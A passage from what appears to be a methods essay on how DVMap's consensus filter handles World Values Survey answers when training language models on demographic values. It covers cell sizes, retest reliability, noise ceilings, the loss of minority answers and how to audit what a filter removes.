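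If the World Values Survey interviewed ten times as many people, researchers would know much more about what each group thinks, but the filter would keep fewer of the cells that already had two or more respondents. Many single-respondent cells would also gain more respondents and start to fail. With a large enough survey, the filter would keep almost nothing except questions on which practically everyone in a group agrees.

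Adding attributes raises the share of cells with zero entropy because it makes the cells smaller, even if the new attributes have nothing to do with values. If Zhu and colleagues had also recorded each person's region and number of siblings, more of the cells would have had zero entropy. With enough attributes, every respondent would be alone in a cell, and the corpus would show perfect consensus on everything. The share of cells with zero entropy is therefore no evidence that detailed profiles identify groups who think alike.

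A better test is to draw pairs of respondents with the same profile and count how often they agree. The result estimates $\sum_k p_k^2$ and doesn't systematically change with cell size. A cell with one respondent has no pairs, so it rightly gets no score. If pairs with the same 11 attributes agree much more often than pairs who share only a country, the extra attributes are informative.

By that standard, the reported removal rate looks surprisingly low. If the filter removed 9.2% of all samples, then 23.6 of the 32.8 percentage points in shared cells survived, a pass rate of 72%. Even if every shared cell had only two members and two possible answers, the typical split would have to be about 83 to 17 to produce that rate. If the 9.2% refers only to overlapping samples, the split would have to be about 95 to 5. Someone who always guessed the most common answer in each shared cell would then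 be right at least 72% of the time, while the trained model is right 48.6% of the time on new profiles. Perhaps people with common profiles are unusually alike, or the model is far from the best possible predictor. The percentages may also count something that the paper doesn't explain.

Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that the recorded answer is the majority's, either. In the 60/40 group, a lone respondent gives the minority answer 40% of the time. When two respondents agree, they agree on the minority answer in $0.16/0.52 = 31\%$ of cases, and when five agree, they do so in 12%.

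### How much dissent a unanimous cell can hide

The same arithmetic gives a limit on how divided a group could be when everyone interviewed agreed. Let $d$ be the share of the whole group who would give some other answer. The chance of meeting none of them in $n$ interviews is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $d$ gives a 95% upper bound on dissent:

$$d_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If dissent were any higher than this, a unanimous sample would turn up less than one time in twenty.

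For a single respondent the bound is 95%, so one answer rules out almost nothing. For two it is 78%, so two women may agree even if more than three quarters of their group disagrees with them. The bound falls to 45% for five respondents, 26% for ten and 9.5% for thirty. It takes 59 unanimous respondents to rule out dissent above 5%, and 299 to rule out dissent above 1%.

These figures assume that the survey sampled the members of a cell independently. Many national teams sample in stages, choosing districts first and then households within them, so people with the same profile may also be neighbours. Neighbours probably resemble each other more than two random members of the group do. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence and the true bound is higher.

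On the other hand, the formula uses only the cell's own answers. If nearly everyone in neighbouring cells says that family is very important, two more people who say so are probably typical of their group, and 78% is much too pessimistic. Partial pooling uses this information, but DVMap's filter doesn't, since it applies the same rule to a question about family as to one about homosexual couples as parents.

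### Setting a minimum cell size

Other researchers who work with survey subgroups usually require a minimum number of respondents. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, count a subgroup's answer to a question only if at least 30 of its members answered it. They grouped the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. This gave them 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists (517 people) and Indian Muslims (36). *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) is stricter and forms cells only from categories with at least 100 respondents. If 100 respondents all agreed, dissent above 3% in the wider group would be unlikely.

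Thirty is a convention, and whether it is enough depends on the purpose. Tan and colleagues train models on each subgroup's modal answer, even when it isn't unanimous, so they need enough people to tell which answer is most common. For a group divided 60/40, a sample of 30 puts the minority ahead about 10% of the time and produces a tie another 8% of the time. For a group divided 80/20, it almost never puts the minority ahead.

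Tan and colleagues also checked whether the most common answer's lead over its nearest rival depended on subgroup size, and found essentially no correlation (−0.007). They conclude that the differences between their subgroups are not an artefact of small samples. Smaller groups therefore don't have systematically narrower leads, which is reassuring, but a ten-point lead among 36 people is still much less certain than one among 517.

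DVMap could not require at least 30 respondents per profile while keeping its 11 attributes. If 32.8% of the 21,604 respondents share a profile with someone else, those roughly 7,100 people could fill at most 236 profiles of 30. The real number must be far smaller, since many shared profiles probably have only two or three members.

### What each repair costs

The simplest fix is to require at least two respondents, which removes the single-respondent cells, where agreement is true by definition. This would also remove 69% to 74% of the corpus, leaving about 14,600 to 17,200 samples. In Jamison and Gurevych's experiments with annotated text, strict filters did harm when they left too few examples, and the same could happen here. The remaining people would also have more common profiles, so the training data would include fewer unusual combinations of attributes. A minimum of two would still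 let through half of the groups that are split 60/40.

Raising the minimum cell size further while still requiring unanimity would discard nearly every question without an obvious answer, because larger cells are less likely to be unanimous. A minimum size makes sense only if the rule also allows some dissent.

Suppose the filter kept every cell in which at least 80% of respondents agreed. A group that divides 90/10 would pass 93% of the time with ten respondents and 97% of the time with thirty. A group that divides 70/30 would pass 38% of the time with ten and 16% with thirty. More data therefore makes this rule more accurate, whereas under a unanimity rule the 90/10 group's chance of passing falls from 35% to 4%. In cells with fewer than five respondents, however, the 80% rule still requires unanimity, because a single dissenter brings agreement below 80%.

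If DVMap tolerated some dissent within a cell, its training would treat an 80% majority exactly like a unanimous cell. Developers could avoid that by storing the shares alongside the answer, but this would move them toward a different kind of target. The threshold is also arbitrary, so they would have to test whether 75% or 90% gives different results.

The remaining option is to use coarser cells. *ACE-Align* uses four attributes with two values each: sex, education, urban or rural residence, and whether the person is married. That makes 16 cells per country, with an average of 75 people per cell in Egypt and 163 in Great Britain. These cells are large enough to estimate how opinion divides within them, and *ACE-Align* scores models against those full distributions. But *ACE-Align* lists as a limitation that two-way categories simplify how people identify themselves. "Not married" covers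 both a 20-year-old student and an 80-year-old widow, and religion isn't among the attributes.

Tan and colleagues keep finer categories but combine only two at a time, so they have a target for Malays aged 55 to 64 but none for Malay women of that age. In either design, wider cells contain more real disagreement, so fewer would pass a consensus filter. Wider cells also bring the method closer to the national labels that Zhu and colleagues wanted to move away from.

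Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report cell sizes and compare coarse and fine estimates on the same questions before relying on the finer ones. For a corpus like DVMap's, reporting cell sizes would mean publishing how many examples are based on one respondent, how many on two, and so on, which would take almost no work. If adding income to a profile barely changes the estimates on a question, or changes them by no more than chance would, the developer can leave income out for that question and gain larger cells.

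### Whether single respondents belong in the data

There is a good case for keeping cells with one respondent. Each contains a real person's answer, and the model learns from all the profiles together. A researcher studying income and life satisfaction doesn't need two people with the same income, because they can find the pattern by comparing many people with different incomes. Similarly, a model can learn how religion relates to views on homosexual parents from thousands of people who each have a unique profile. Discarding these cells would remove most of the survey and exclude anyone whose circumstances are unusual.

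This defence is right about the value of the data, but it weakens the case for the filter. The filter keeps the answer of a person who is the only respondent with her profile, but removes the answers of two people who share a profile and disagree. If her answer is useful even though she may be untypical, so are theirs. They are better evidence about their group than she is about hers, because they at least show that the group is divided.

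The filter also leaves much of the contradiction between answers in place. Two Brazilian women might have identical profiles except that one has a middle income and the other a high one. If one agrees that men make better political leaders and the other disagrees, the filter keeps both answers because the profiles differ. The model can then only learn to predict the disagreement from income, whatever its real cause. Preventing such false explanations was the best reason for the filter, but for most of the corpus it has no answers from matching profiles to compare.

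Zhu and colleagues' comparison of strict filtering with majority voting doesn't address this problem, because both versions include cells with only one respondent. A more informative experiment would train one model on cells where several respondents all agree and another on the same number of single-respondent cells, matched by question and country. If the two models did equally well, agreement between respondents would be adding little.

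The word "consensus" implies that several people could have disagreed and didn't. At most about a third of DVMap's corpus meets that description, and much of that third probably comes from cells with only two or three respondents. When a cell has one respondent, the "sociological role" that DVMap is meant to capture is just that person's answer, shaped by all her traits and experiences. "Uncontradicted" would be a more accurate name for the answers the filter selects.

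## Find out whether the remaining disagreement is noise

Zhu and colleagues treat disagreement within a cell as noise from unrecorded influences. But noise ordinarily means random error that would average out if an interviewer asked the same people many times.

When two women with the same profile disagree about whether men make better political leaders, there are at least four possible explanations:

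- One of them answered carelessly, or has no settled view and would have said something else the next day.
- They understood the question differently. One thought of the politicians she has seen in office, the other of natural ability.
- They differ in a way that the profile leaves out, such as how their mothers lived.
- They know and have experienced much the same things, but weigh them differently.

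Only careless or unsettled answers are noise in the ordinary sense. If the question is ambiguous, the remedy is to reword it. If the women differ in upbringing or judgement, both answers are accurate. Upbringing and judgement are often hard to separate, since a sufficiently detailed biography might predict any judgement. This hardly matters for the filter, because a predictable answer can still be sincere.

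### Ask the same people again

The most direct way to test whether answers are stable is to ask the same people again. The World Values Survey interviews new people in each wave, so the evidence has to come from other surveys. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and asked them again two weeks later. Across 150 questions, participants repeated their first answer 79.5% of the time. About one in five answers therefore changed within two weeks, and few of those can have been real changes of mind.

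Political scientists have argued about such figures for decades. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same Americans about policy issues two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many people have no real opinion on such issues and answer more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of this noise came from vague questions, and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable.

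Later work gives some support to the idea that people have stable underlying opinions. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results were complex but fitted a model of settled dispositions better than one in which people actively update their beliefs. If people mostly vary around a settled position, much of the change from one interview to the next is noise.

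Survey researchers usually express stability as reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than random error. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) estimated it from panels in seven countries that interviewed the same people repeatedly for up to 20 years. The model treats a change in someone's answer as real if it tends to carry over to later interviews and as error if it disappears. Reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions, such as household size, and about 0.77 for self-assessments. The self-assessments included satisfaction with life and with household finances, two of DVMap's 16 questions.

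Answers on some subjects are much less reliable. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* reports a reliability above 0.70 for 133 of 293 questions and below 0.40 for only 15. Most of those 15 concerned racial stereotypes or racial and gender discrimination. DVMap's question about men as political leaders is on a similar subject, so it would be a good one to retest first.

Antoun and Cernat also found significantly lower reliability in Russia and South Korea than in the other five countries, which included Germany, Britain and the United States. If the same holds for the World Values Survey, a unanimity rule will discard more Russian cells than German ones even where Russians agree with each other just as much. Respondents also make errors in reporting their own circumstances. Income had a reliability of roughly 0.85 to 0.95, so some people who seem to share a profile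 belong in different cells.

Wording accounts for part of the instability. Questions about health "in general" had a reliability of 0.85, against 0.81 for questions about current health, and satisfaction questions were more reliable with ten-point scales (0.81) than with five- or seven-point ones (0.75). These comparisons are only suggestive because the national surveys differ in other ways. A retest also misses ambiguity that a respondent resolves the same way each time. A woman who always takes "better leaders" to mean "more experienced leaders" will repeat her answer, and only a follow-up question about what she meant would reveal the misunderstanding.

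Retests can overstate the reliability of answers when people remember what they said last time, and understate it when people's circumstances change between surveys. For example, the recession of 2007–2009 changed many Americans' employment, which made questions about unemployment and working hours look unreliable.

### Work out the noise ceiling

If people don't always repeat their own answers, nobody can predict those answers perfectly. The best accuracy any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling, and it is probably somewhat higher than the retest figure of 79.5%.

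Let $q_k$ be the chance that a particular person gives answer $k$ on any given day. If her two interviews are independent, she repeats herself with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. A predictor who knew her leanings exactly would always guess her most likely answer and be right with probability $\max_k q_k$. The two are related by

$$\sum_k q_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k q_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}.$$

The same bounds hold for averages over many people and questions. A retest rate of 79.5% therefore puts the ceiling between 79.5% and $\sqrt{0.795} = 89.2\%$.

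The best predictor's accuracy within that range depends on whose answers are unstable. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question 59% of people always give the same answer and the other 41% flip a coin, as Converse imagined. The retest rate is $0.59 + 0.41/2 = 79.5\%$, and the best predictor is also right 79.5% of the time. If instead everyone has a real leaning and gives their usual answer 88.4% of the time, the retest rate is still $0.884^2 + 0.116^2 = 79.5\%$, but the best predictor is right 88.4% of the time.

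DVMap's 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.6% on new profiles. The comparison with Park and colleagues' study is rough because the questions, countries and answer scales differ. But instability could explain most of the model's errors only if answers to the World Values Survey were far less stable than the answers in that study.

### Compare two people with one person asked twice

A predictor that sees only a demographic profile faces a lower limit, because people with the same profile may have different leanings. To find out how much of their disagreement is instability, a developer needs two rates. One is how often two people with the same profile give the same answer, $A_{\text{pair}}$. The other is how often one person gives the same answer twice, $A_{\text{self}}$. If everyone with a profile had identical leanings, the two would be equal. Otherwise,

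$$\text{share of disagreement due to instability} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{self}}}{1 - A_{\text{pair}}}.$$

Suppose that pairs of married Catholic women give the same answer about political leaders 60% of the time, and that each woman repeats her own answer 80% of the time when asked again. Pairs disagree 40% of the time, and the instability of individual answers alone would produce disagreement 20% of the time, so half of the disagreement is noise and half reflects lasting differences.

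Park and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. They trained a language model to predict people's answers from demographics, and it was right 62.2% of the time. If that is about as well as anyone can do with demographics, people who share a profile agree with each other at most 62.2% of the time, because pairs can't agree more often than people give the most common answer. Instability then accounts for at most $20.5/37.8 = 54\%$ of the disagreement within profiles. The actual share is probably lower. For example, if a group splits 62%, 25% and 13% among three answers, pairs agree only 46% of the time, and instability explains 38% of the disagreement.

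For answers on a numerical scale, developers can divide the variance in a similar way. Suppose demographic profiles explain 20% of the variance in life satisfaction. With a reliability of 0.77, random error explains another 23%. The remaining 57% is stable variation between people with the same profile.

This calculation goes wrong if the cells are small. When a cell contains only one respondent, her profile seems to explain all her answers, including any she gave by mistake. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for sampling error by dividing each society's respondents into two halves and counting only the differences between societies that appear in both. Even between whole societies, about a fifth of the variance was sampling noise. The share would be far larger for cells of two or three people.

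### Add what the profile leaves out

If unrecorded facts cause the disagreement, recording more of them should make answers easier to predict. The test must use people whose answers the model has not seen, because extra attributes also leave fewer people in each cell, which creates meaningless agreement. Park and colleagues ran such a test by giving models different amounts of information about each participant, including a two-hour interview about the person's life, and withholding the answers the models had to predict.

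| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Demographics, with training on other participants' answers | 62.2% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with training | 75.2% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

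Predicting the most common answer scores 20.2 points below the retest. Training on demographics closes 2.9 points of that gap, while training on interviews and survey answers closes 15.9. Most of what a demographic model misses is therefore stable and can be learned, so it is hard to call it noise.

The experiment doesn't show whether the missing information is about people's circumstances or their judgements. The survey answers are mostly opinions themselves, and Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain an explicit answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. All the participants were Americans who answered in English. The result is still encouraging for a developer who has only survey data, because a respondent's other answers did as well as a two-hour interview.

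*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023), an earlier study, had a similar result. It compared Americans who matched on eight attributes in Pew Research Center surveys. Matching pairs had a Cohen's kappa of around 0.4 to 0.5, where 0 means two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. In one of the paper's examples, two Asian women who are both political independents disagree about whether it is essential for gun owners with children to keep their guns unloaded.

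A kappa of 0.5 is a fair amount of agreement, but demographics may not be the cause, since some answers are popular with nearly everyone. Prediction accuracy is better evidence of how much demographics matter. The GPT-3 model that Hwang and colleagues used predicted a person's answers correctly 43% of the time with no information about the person, 47% with demographics and political ideology, and 52% with eight of the person's relevant past opinions. Adding demographics and ideology to the opinions raised accuracy only to 54%.

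### How far demographics predict opinion

Research on annotators, the people who label text for training AI systems, is less encouraging. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten collections of subjective labels, such as ratings of toxicity and politeness. Annotators' personal characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation, even though some of the collections recorded attitudes as well as demographics. Such characteristics explained 72% of the variation in Americans' presidential votes in 2012, but that figure also relies on political attitudes and behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how much age, sex and income could explain alone.

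The text and the annotators' recorded characteristics together left between 25% and 70% of the variation in the labels unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest personality, moral beliefs and lived experience as possible causes. Their regression can't separate these from carelessness, because it didn't use repeated ratings by the same person.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether each of 5,002 annotators would rate a comment as toxic. They added components for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned annotators to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones, or over a model with no groups. However, these models had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, so the result shows that demographics add little when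 those ratings are available and leaves open how useful they are without them.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model predicts individual annotators' ratings better when given their age, gender, race and education, using 2,614 annotators and five tasks. These attributes improved predictions when the model had seen an annotator's other ratings in training, but made almost no difference for annotators it had never seen. The improvement came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, because the model could use the combination to identify the individual. There was no consistent gain for annotators with common profiles.

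That is a warning for any corpus made up largely of single-respondent profiles, as DVMap's is. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in their main test by using profiles that don't appear in training. The 2025 study also found that giving the model each annotator's identity improved its predictions of how ratings would divide, especially on the texts that annotators disagreed about most. Knowing the annotators' identities could not have helped if their disagreement were pure noise.

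Demographics may well predict people's stated values better than their judgments of comments. A profile that records religion should be a good guide to how important religion is in someone's life. But research on values also finds wide variation within groups. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three sets of surveys, including one of 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. A person's country is therefore a weak guide to how their priorities differ from other people's.

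Such comparisons tend to overstate how much people within a country really differ, because individual answers contain random error that largely cancels out in a national average. A fair comparison would first subtract that error, which requires the reliability figures.

In the study by Wightman and colleagues, country and 15 other variables explained 28% to 43% of the variation in people's agreement with language models, not in their opinions. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, someone who answers 1 and someone who answers 5 get the same agreement score despite holding opposite views. Each score also averages dozens of questions, which partly cancels out random slips, so demographics would probably explain less of the variation in any single answer.

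They also found that letting the variables interact, so that the effect of income could depend on religion, for example, barely improved the predictions for most of the models. If the same is true of opinions, a demographic cell defined by 11 attributes at once adds little information beyond the attributes taken separately.

### What the correlation of −0.857 can mean

Zhu and colleagues found that their model was less accurate on questions with higher entropy, with a correlation of −0.857. They attribute this to controversy, but several other causes would produce the same correlation.

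The simplest explanation for a negative correlation between accuracy and entropy is arithmetic. Imagine a model that ignores demographics and always gives the most popular answer. On four questions with four options each, suppose the most popular answer gets 90%, 70%, 50% and 40% of the responses, and the rest divide equally among the other options. The model's accuracy equals those percentages, and the entropies are 0.43, 0.94, 1.24 and 1.33, so the correlation between the two is −0.98. We should therefore expect a strong negative correlation even if a model has learned nothing about how values relate to circumstances.

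The number of answer options has a similar effect. The question about homosexual couples as parents has five options, and the satisfaction questions have three after grouping. Extra options raise the maximum entropy and make a correct guess less likely.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that entropy also distorted a measure of how well models represent different groups. The study asked 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and varied the order of the options. The models' answers were then close to random, so the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. High entropy made models look better in that study and worse in DVMap's, but neither score depended on whether the model understood the group.

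Instability could also contribute, since questions that people answer inconsistently will have more varied answers and be harder to predict. Unrecorded attributes and real controversy could contribute too. A single correlation across 16 questions can't separate these causes. To separate them, a developer would need three figures for each question: the model's accuracy, the share of people who give the most common answer, and the retest rate. The gap between the first two shows how much the model has gained from the profile. A low retest rate indicates that part of the difficulty is noise.

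### Where the filter is right to distrust an answer

Filtering can work well when people in a cell share a view and differ only because some of them answer by mistake. Suppose that every member leans the same way on a yes-or-no question but gives the other answer 11.6% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the filter keeps only pairs of respondents who agree, their answer is misleading in $0.116^2/0.795 = 1.7\%$ of the cases that pass, compared with 11.6% for a lone respondent. The filter removes about one pair in five, but those pairs gave one answer each way and so contain no information about which way the group leans.

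In larger cells, the same rule discards good evidence. Ten people who all lean the same way would give ten identical answers only 29% of the time, so the filter would reject the cell the other 71% of the time. Taking the majority's answer instead would identify the shared view more than 99% of the time. The filter also can't detect unstable answers in cells with one respondent, which make up most of DVMap's corpus.

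The filter is therefore most useful for cells of two or three people and for questions on which people with the same profile disagree barely more often than one person changes her answer when asked again. On a question that people usually answer the same way twice, a split between two respondents is more likely to be a real difference, and discarding it removes two accurate answers.

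## Find out which people and views the filter removes

Take ten people who share a demographic profile. An interviewer asks whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and seven agree while three disagree. A developer can record this cell in three ways:

| Treatment | What the training data record | Whose answers are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus filtering | Nothing | All ten people's |
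| Majority vote | "Agree" | Those of the three who disagree |
| Distribution | 70% agree, 30% disagree | Nobody's |

If seven of ten people with the same profile agree, majority vote presents their view as what a person with that profile thinks, which is wrong about the other three. Filtering avoids this mistake, but it discards the views of all ten.

DVMap's prompt requires the model to choose one option for any profile it receives, so the model has to infer an answer for this missing cell from similar profiles. If most people with similar profiles agree, it will probably answer "agree", which leaves out the three dissenters' view, as majority vote would have.

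### Minority answers survive less often

Within a single divided cell, the filter treats both sides alike. Across many cells it doesn't, because a person's answer survives only if everyone else in the cell gives the same one, and that happens more often to people with popular views. If a share $p_k$ of a group gives answer $k$, and each cell has $n$ respondents, that answer's share of the surviving data is

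$$\frac{p_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,n}}.$$

Suppose many groups divide 70 to 30 and the survey reaches two people in each. Both give the majority's answer in 49% of groups and the minority's in 9%, so the minority's share of the answers that pass the filter is 9/58, or 16%, instead of 30%. With five people per group, it is 1.4%. Surveying more people per group brings the filtered data closer to what majority vote would have recorded, but far fewer groups pass the filter.

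Real survey answers show the same skew. The World Values Survey's *Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples (Q36)* (2023) lists the responses of 1,528 people in Germany, of whom 1,391 chose one of the five options. The last column below shows what would remain if the filter were applied to random pairs of them.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Share of surviving answers |
|---|---|---|
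| Agree strongly | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Agree | 40.5% | 58.2% |
| Neither | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| Disagree | 14.4% | 7.3% |
| Disagree strongly | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The filter reduces the two forms of disagreement from 19.7% of the answers to 8.3%. Only 28% of the pairs pass. About a third of the pairs that fail differ only in strength, such as when one person agrees and the other agrees strongly.

Actual cells should lose fewer dissenting answers than random pairs, since their members share ten attributes besides their country. If opposition is concentrated among, say, devout older men, the members of some of their cells will agree with each other, and their answers will pass the filter. Most of DVMap's corpus also comes from single respondents, whose answers the filter never removes. If 67.2% of the German answers came from such people and the rest came from random pairs, disagreement would fall only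 from 19.7% to about 18.3% of the total. The national totals would therefore change little, and nearly all of the distortion would affect people with common profiles.

### What goes missing with a divided cell

The filter most obviously removes dissenters' answers, as majority voting also does. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, describes majority voting as a main point at which data annotation discriminates against demographic minorities, especially in subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. Sorting people into demographic groups first only partly fixes this, because pulling a model's estimates toward a group average can obscure differences within the group, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out.

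The majority's answers are a loss peculiar to filtering, which gives up the best available guess about a person with this profile.

Filtering also reduces the data on contested questions, such as the one about homosexual parents. But a question can divide a country and still lose little data. If people disagree about the importance of religion mainly because some belong to one and others don't, the profile records that difference, and people within each cell may agree. Questions that divide people of the same faith, income and schooling are likely to lose the most.

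Some models also fail to answer these questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gave no usable answer about homosexual parents for 57 of 98 Singaporean subgroups. Training it on the subgroups' most common answers eliminated its refusals.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses nearly the opposite filter. It trains models on the modal answers of 13 demographic groups and drops a question when all the groups being compared share one modal answer, because such a question can't help a model tell them apart. This seems the better rule for teaching a model how values vary with demographics, since DVMap's filter keeps questions that everyone answers the same way, which contain no information about that variation.

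Finally, the developer no longer knows that the group is divided. Every cell left in the corpus has zero entropy, so a later user can't distinguish a group that disagreed from one that was never surveyed. Agreement statistics won't reveal the problem, because deleting divergent answers improves them. *The Consensus Trap* warns that researchers then mistake manufactured consensus for good data. This loss is the easiest to prevent, since the developer can keep a file of the removed cells with the number of people who gave each answer.

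Hate-speech datasets more often settle disagreement by majority vote than by discarding the items annotators disagree on. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, counts 48 that take a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and nine that discard the disputed items.

### What the choice does to a trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared these treatments. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, with about three raters per reply. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement among raters in five ways, and measured how much less toxic the models became.

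| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

The consensus filter did far worse than anything else, but having less data may explain much of that. Raters differed by at least one point on a five-point scale on 85.3% of the replies, so requiring full agreement probably left around 260 of the 1,761 replies.

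The comparison between averaging and majority vote is more informative, because both should leave roughly one label per reply. Averaging lets a dissenting rating move the label, and it reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote did. That is decent evidence that the minority's ratings were useful, at least for reducing toxicity. The experiment didn't measure whether the model represented its raters faithfully, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily do so.

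Anyone repeating the test on survey data should use a random sample of the unfiltered answers, the same size as the filtered set, as a control. If the filtered set does better than that sample, the benefit comes from agreement and not from the quantity of data.

### People with common profiles lose the most

The filter always keeps the answers of a respondent with a unique profile, so it removes answers only from people who share a profile with someone else. DVMap's filter may have removed as many as 28% of these people's answers.

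People with shared profiles tend to belong to a country's larger religious, linguistic and occupational groups, so the filter isn't simply biased against minorities. It is more likely to remove a married Catholic woman with an ordinary job and an unusual opinion than a Buddhist with an unusual job. But the Buddhist may then represent everyone who resembles her, and if her views are atypical, there is no second respondent with her profile to compare her with.

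A consensus filter keeps more answers from groups that agree more among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the study by Ali and colleagues, it was 0.44 among Black raters of toxicity and 0.35 among White raters, and 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. With cells of equal size, the filter would therefore probably keep more ratings from Black and liberal raters, although the differences in agreement are not evidence that their ratings are more accurate.

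A minimum cell size removes small groups instead. Tan and colleagues require at least 30 respondents, which leaves no target for Singapore's Eurasians (10 people in the sample), Indian Protestants (15) or Indian Catholics (14). When they combine age with religion, the subgroups that meet the minimum cover only 86.3% of respondents. DVMap's rule would have kept any of these people whose full profile was unique. A developer who requires both unanimity and a minimum size will lose dissenters from the large groups and everyone in the small ones.

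### How to audit what was removed

Developers can find out what a filter has done by calculating a retention rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{answers kept}}{\text{valid answers before filtering}}.$$

Anyone using the filter should work out which people and views it removes for each question, country, demographic group and cell size, and compare the mix of answers before and after filtering. Every comparison has to account for cell size, because single-respondent cells always pass and can hide heavy losses in other cells.

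Missing answers should be counted separately. In the German sample, 126 people (8.2%) said they didn't know whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and 11 gave no answer. If a developer deletes these responses before filtering, those people are left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

Zhu and colleagues report an overall removal rate but no rates by question or country, so this example uses hypothetical figures. Suppose 1,000 people in one country answer three of DVMap's questions, and 600 of them have a demographic profile that no one else shares.

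| Question | Kept overall | Kept in shared cells | Minority side's share in shared cells, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of religion | 90% | 75% | 30% → 25% |
| Men as better political leaders | 78% | 45% | 35% → 22% |
| Homosexual couples as parents | 72% | 30% | 30% → 12% |

Among people with shared profiles, the filter removed 70% of the answers about homosexual parents, even though the overall rates look tolerable. Most of the answers it kept come from one side. A developer who saw this could store the full distribution of answers to that question, or at least state that the corpus represents that distribution poorly.

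Comparisons between groups should also account for cell size. Suppose the filter keeps 60% of Catholics' answers and 90% of Buddhists'. If the rates are equal in cells of the same size, the gap exists because Catholics tend to be in larger cells, where unanimity is less likely, and changing the unanimity rule would help. If Catholics lose more answers even in cells of the same size, they disagree more among themselves, and the developer should look for a relevant characteristic that the profile leaves out.

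*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) presents a method for finding out what people disagree about, which retention rates don't show. The method fits a simple model for each annotator that predicts whether they will label a text "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts in it, such as a mention of a weapon. Comparing the models shows where annotators read an instruction differently and where demographic groups prioritize different dangers, which a majority vote would hide. The method doesn't explain why people disagree, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. A developer with survey data could similarly check which of the respondents' other answers predict dissent.

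Outsiders can't check any of this unless the developer publishes the unfiltered answers or the audit itself. Hate speech datasets often don't even report who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* found this omission in 78 datasets, more than half of those it examined.

### What the Singapore study shows about modal answers

Tan and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when developers keep divided groups and train on each group's most common answer. They used the most common answers of 98 Singaporean subgroups to 214 World Values Survey questions. They trained seven open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the subgroups, including combinations such as sex and religion. They tested the models on the other 48, which combined attributes in new ways, such as age with religion.

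Average accuracy on the new subgroups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without this training, reached 57.4%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about the most common answers, and apply it to new combinations of attributes, without any filter for agreement.

The gains were uneven. Tan and colleagues measure inequality as the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup scores, divided by the highest. This gap narrowed from 24.0% to 17.9% for accuracy, but widened from 28.0% to 33.6% for error size (the distance on the response scale between the model's answer and the modal one). They conclude that training can favour subgroups whose views the models already captured better.

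Part of that widening comes from measuring the gap relative to the size of the errors. Among the subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, average errors ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The absolute gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but the relative gap grew from 26% to 33% because every error had become smaller. The other two sets of new subgroups show the same pattern.

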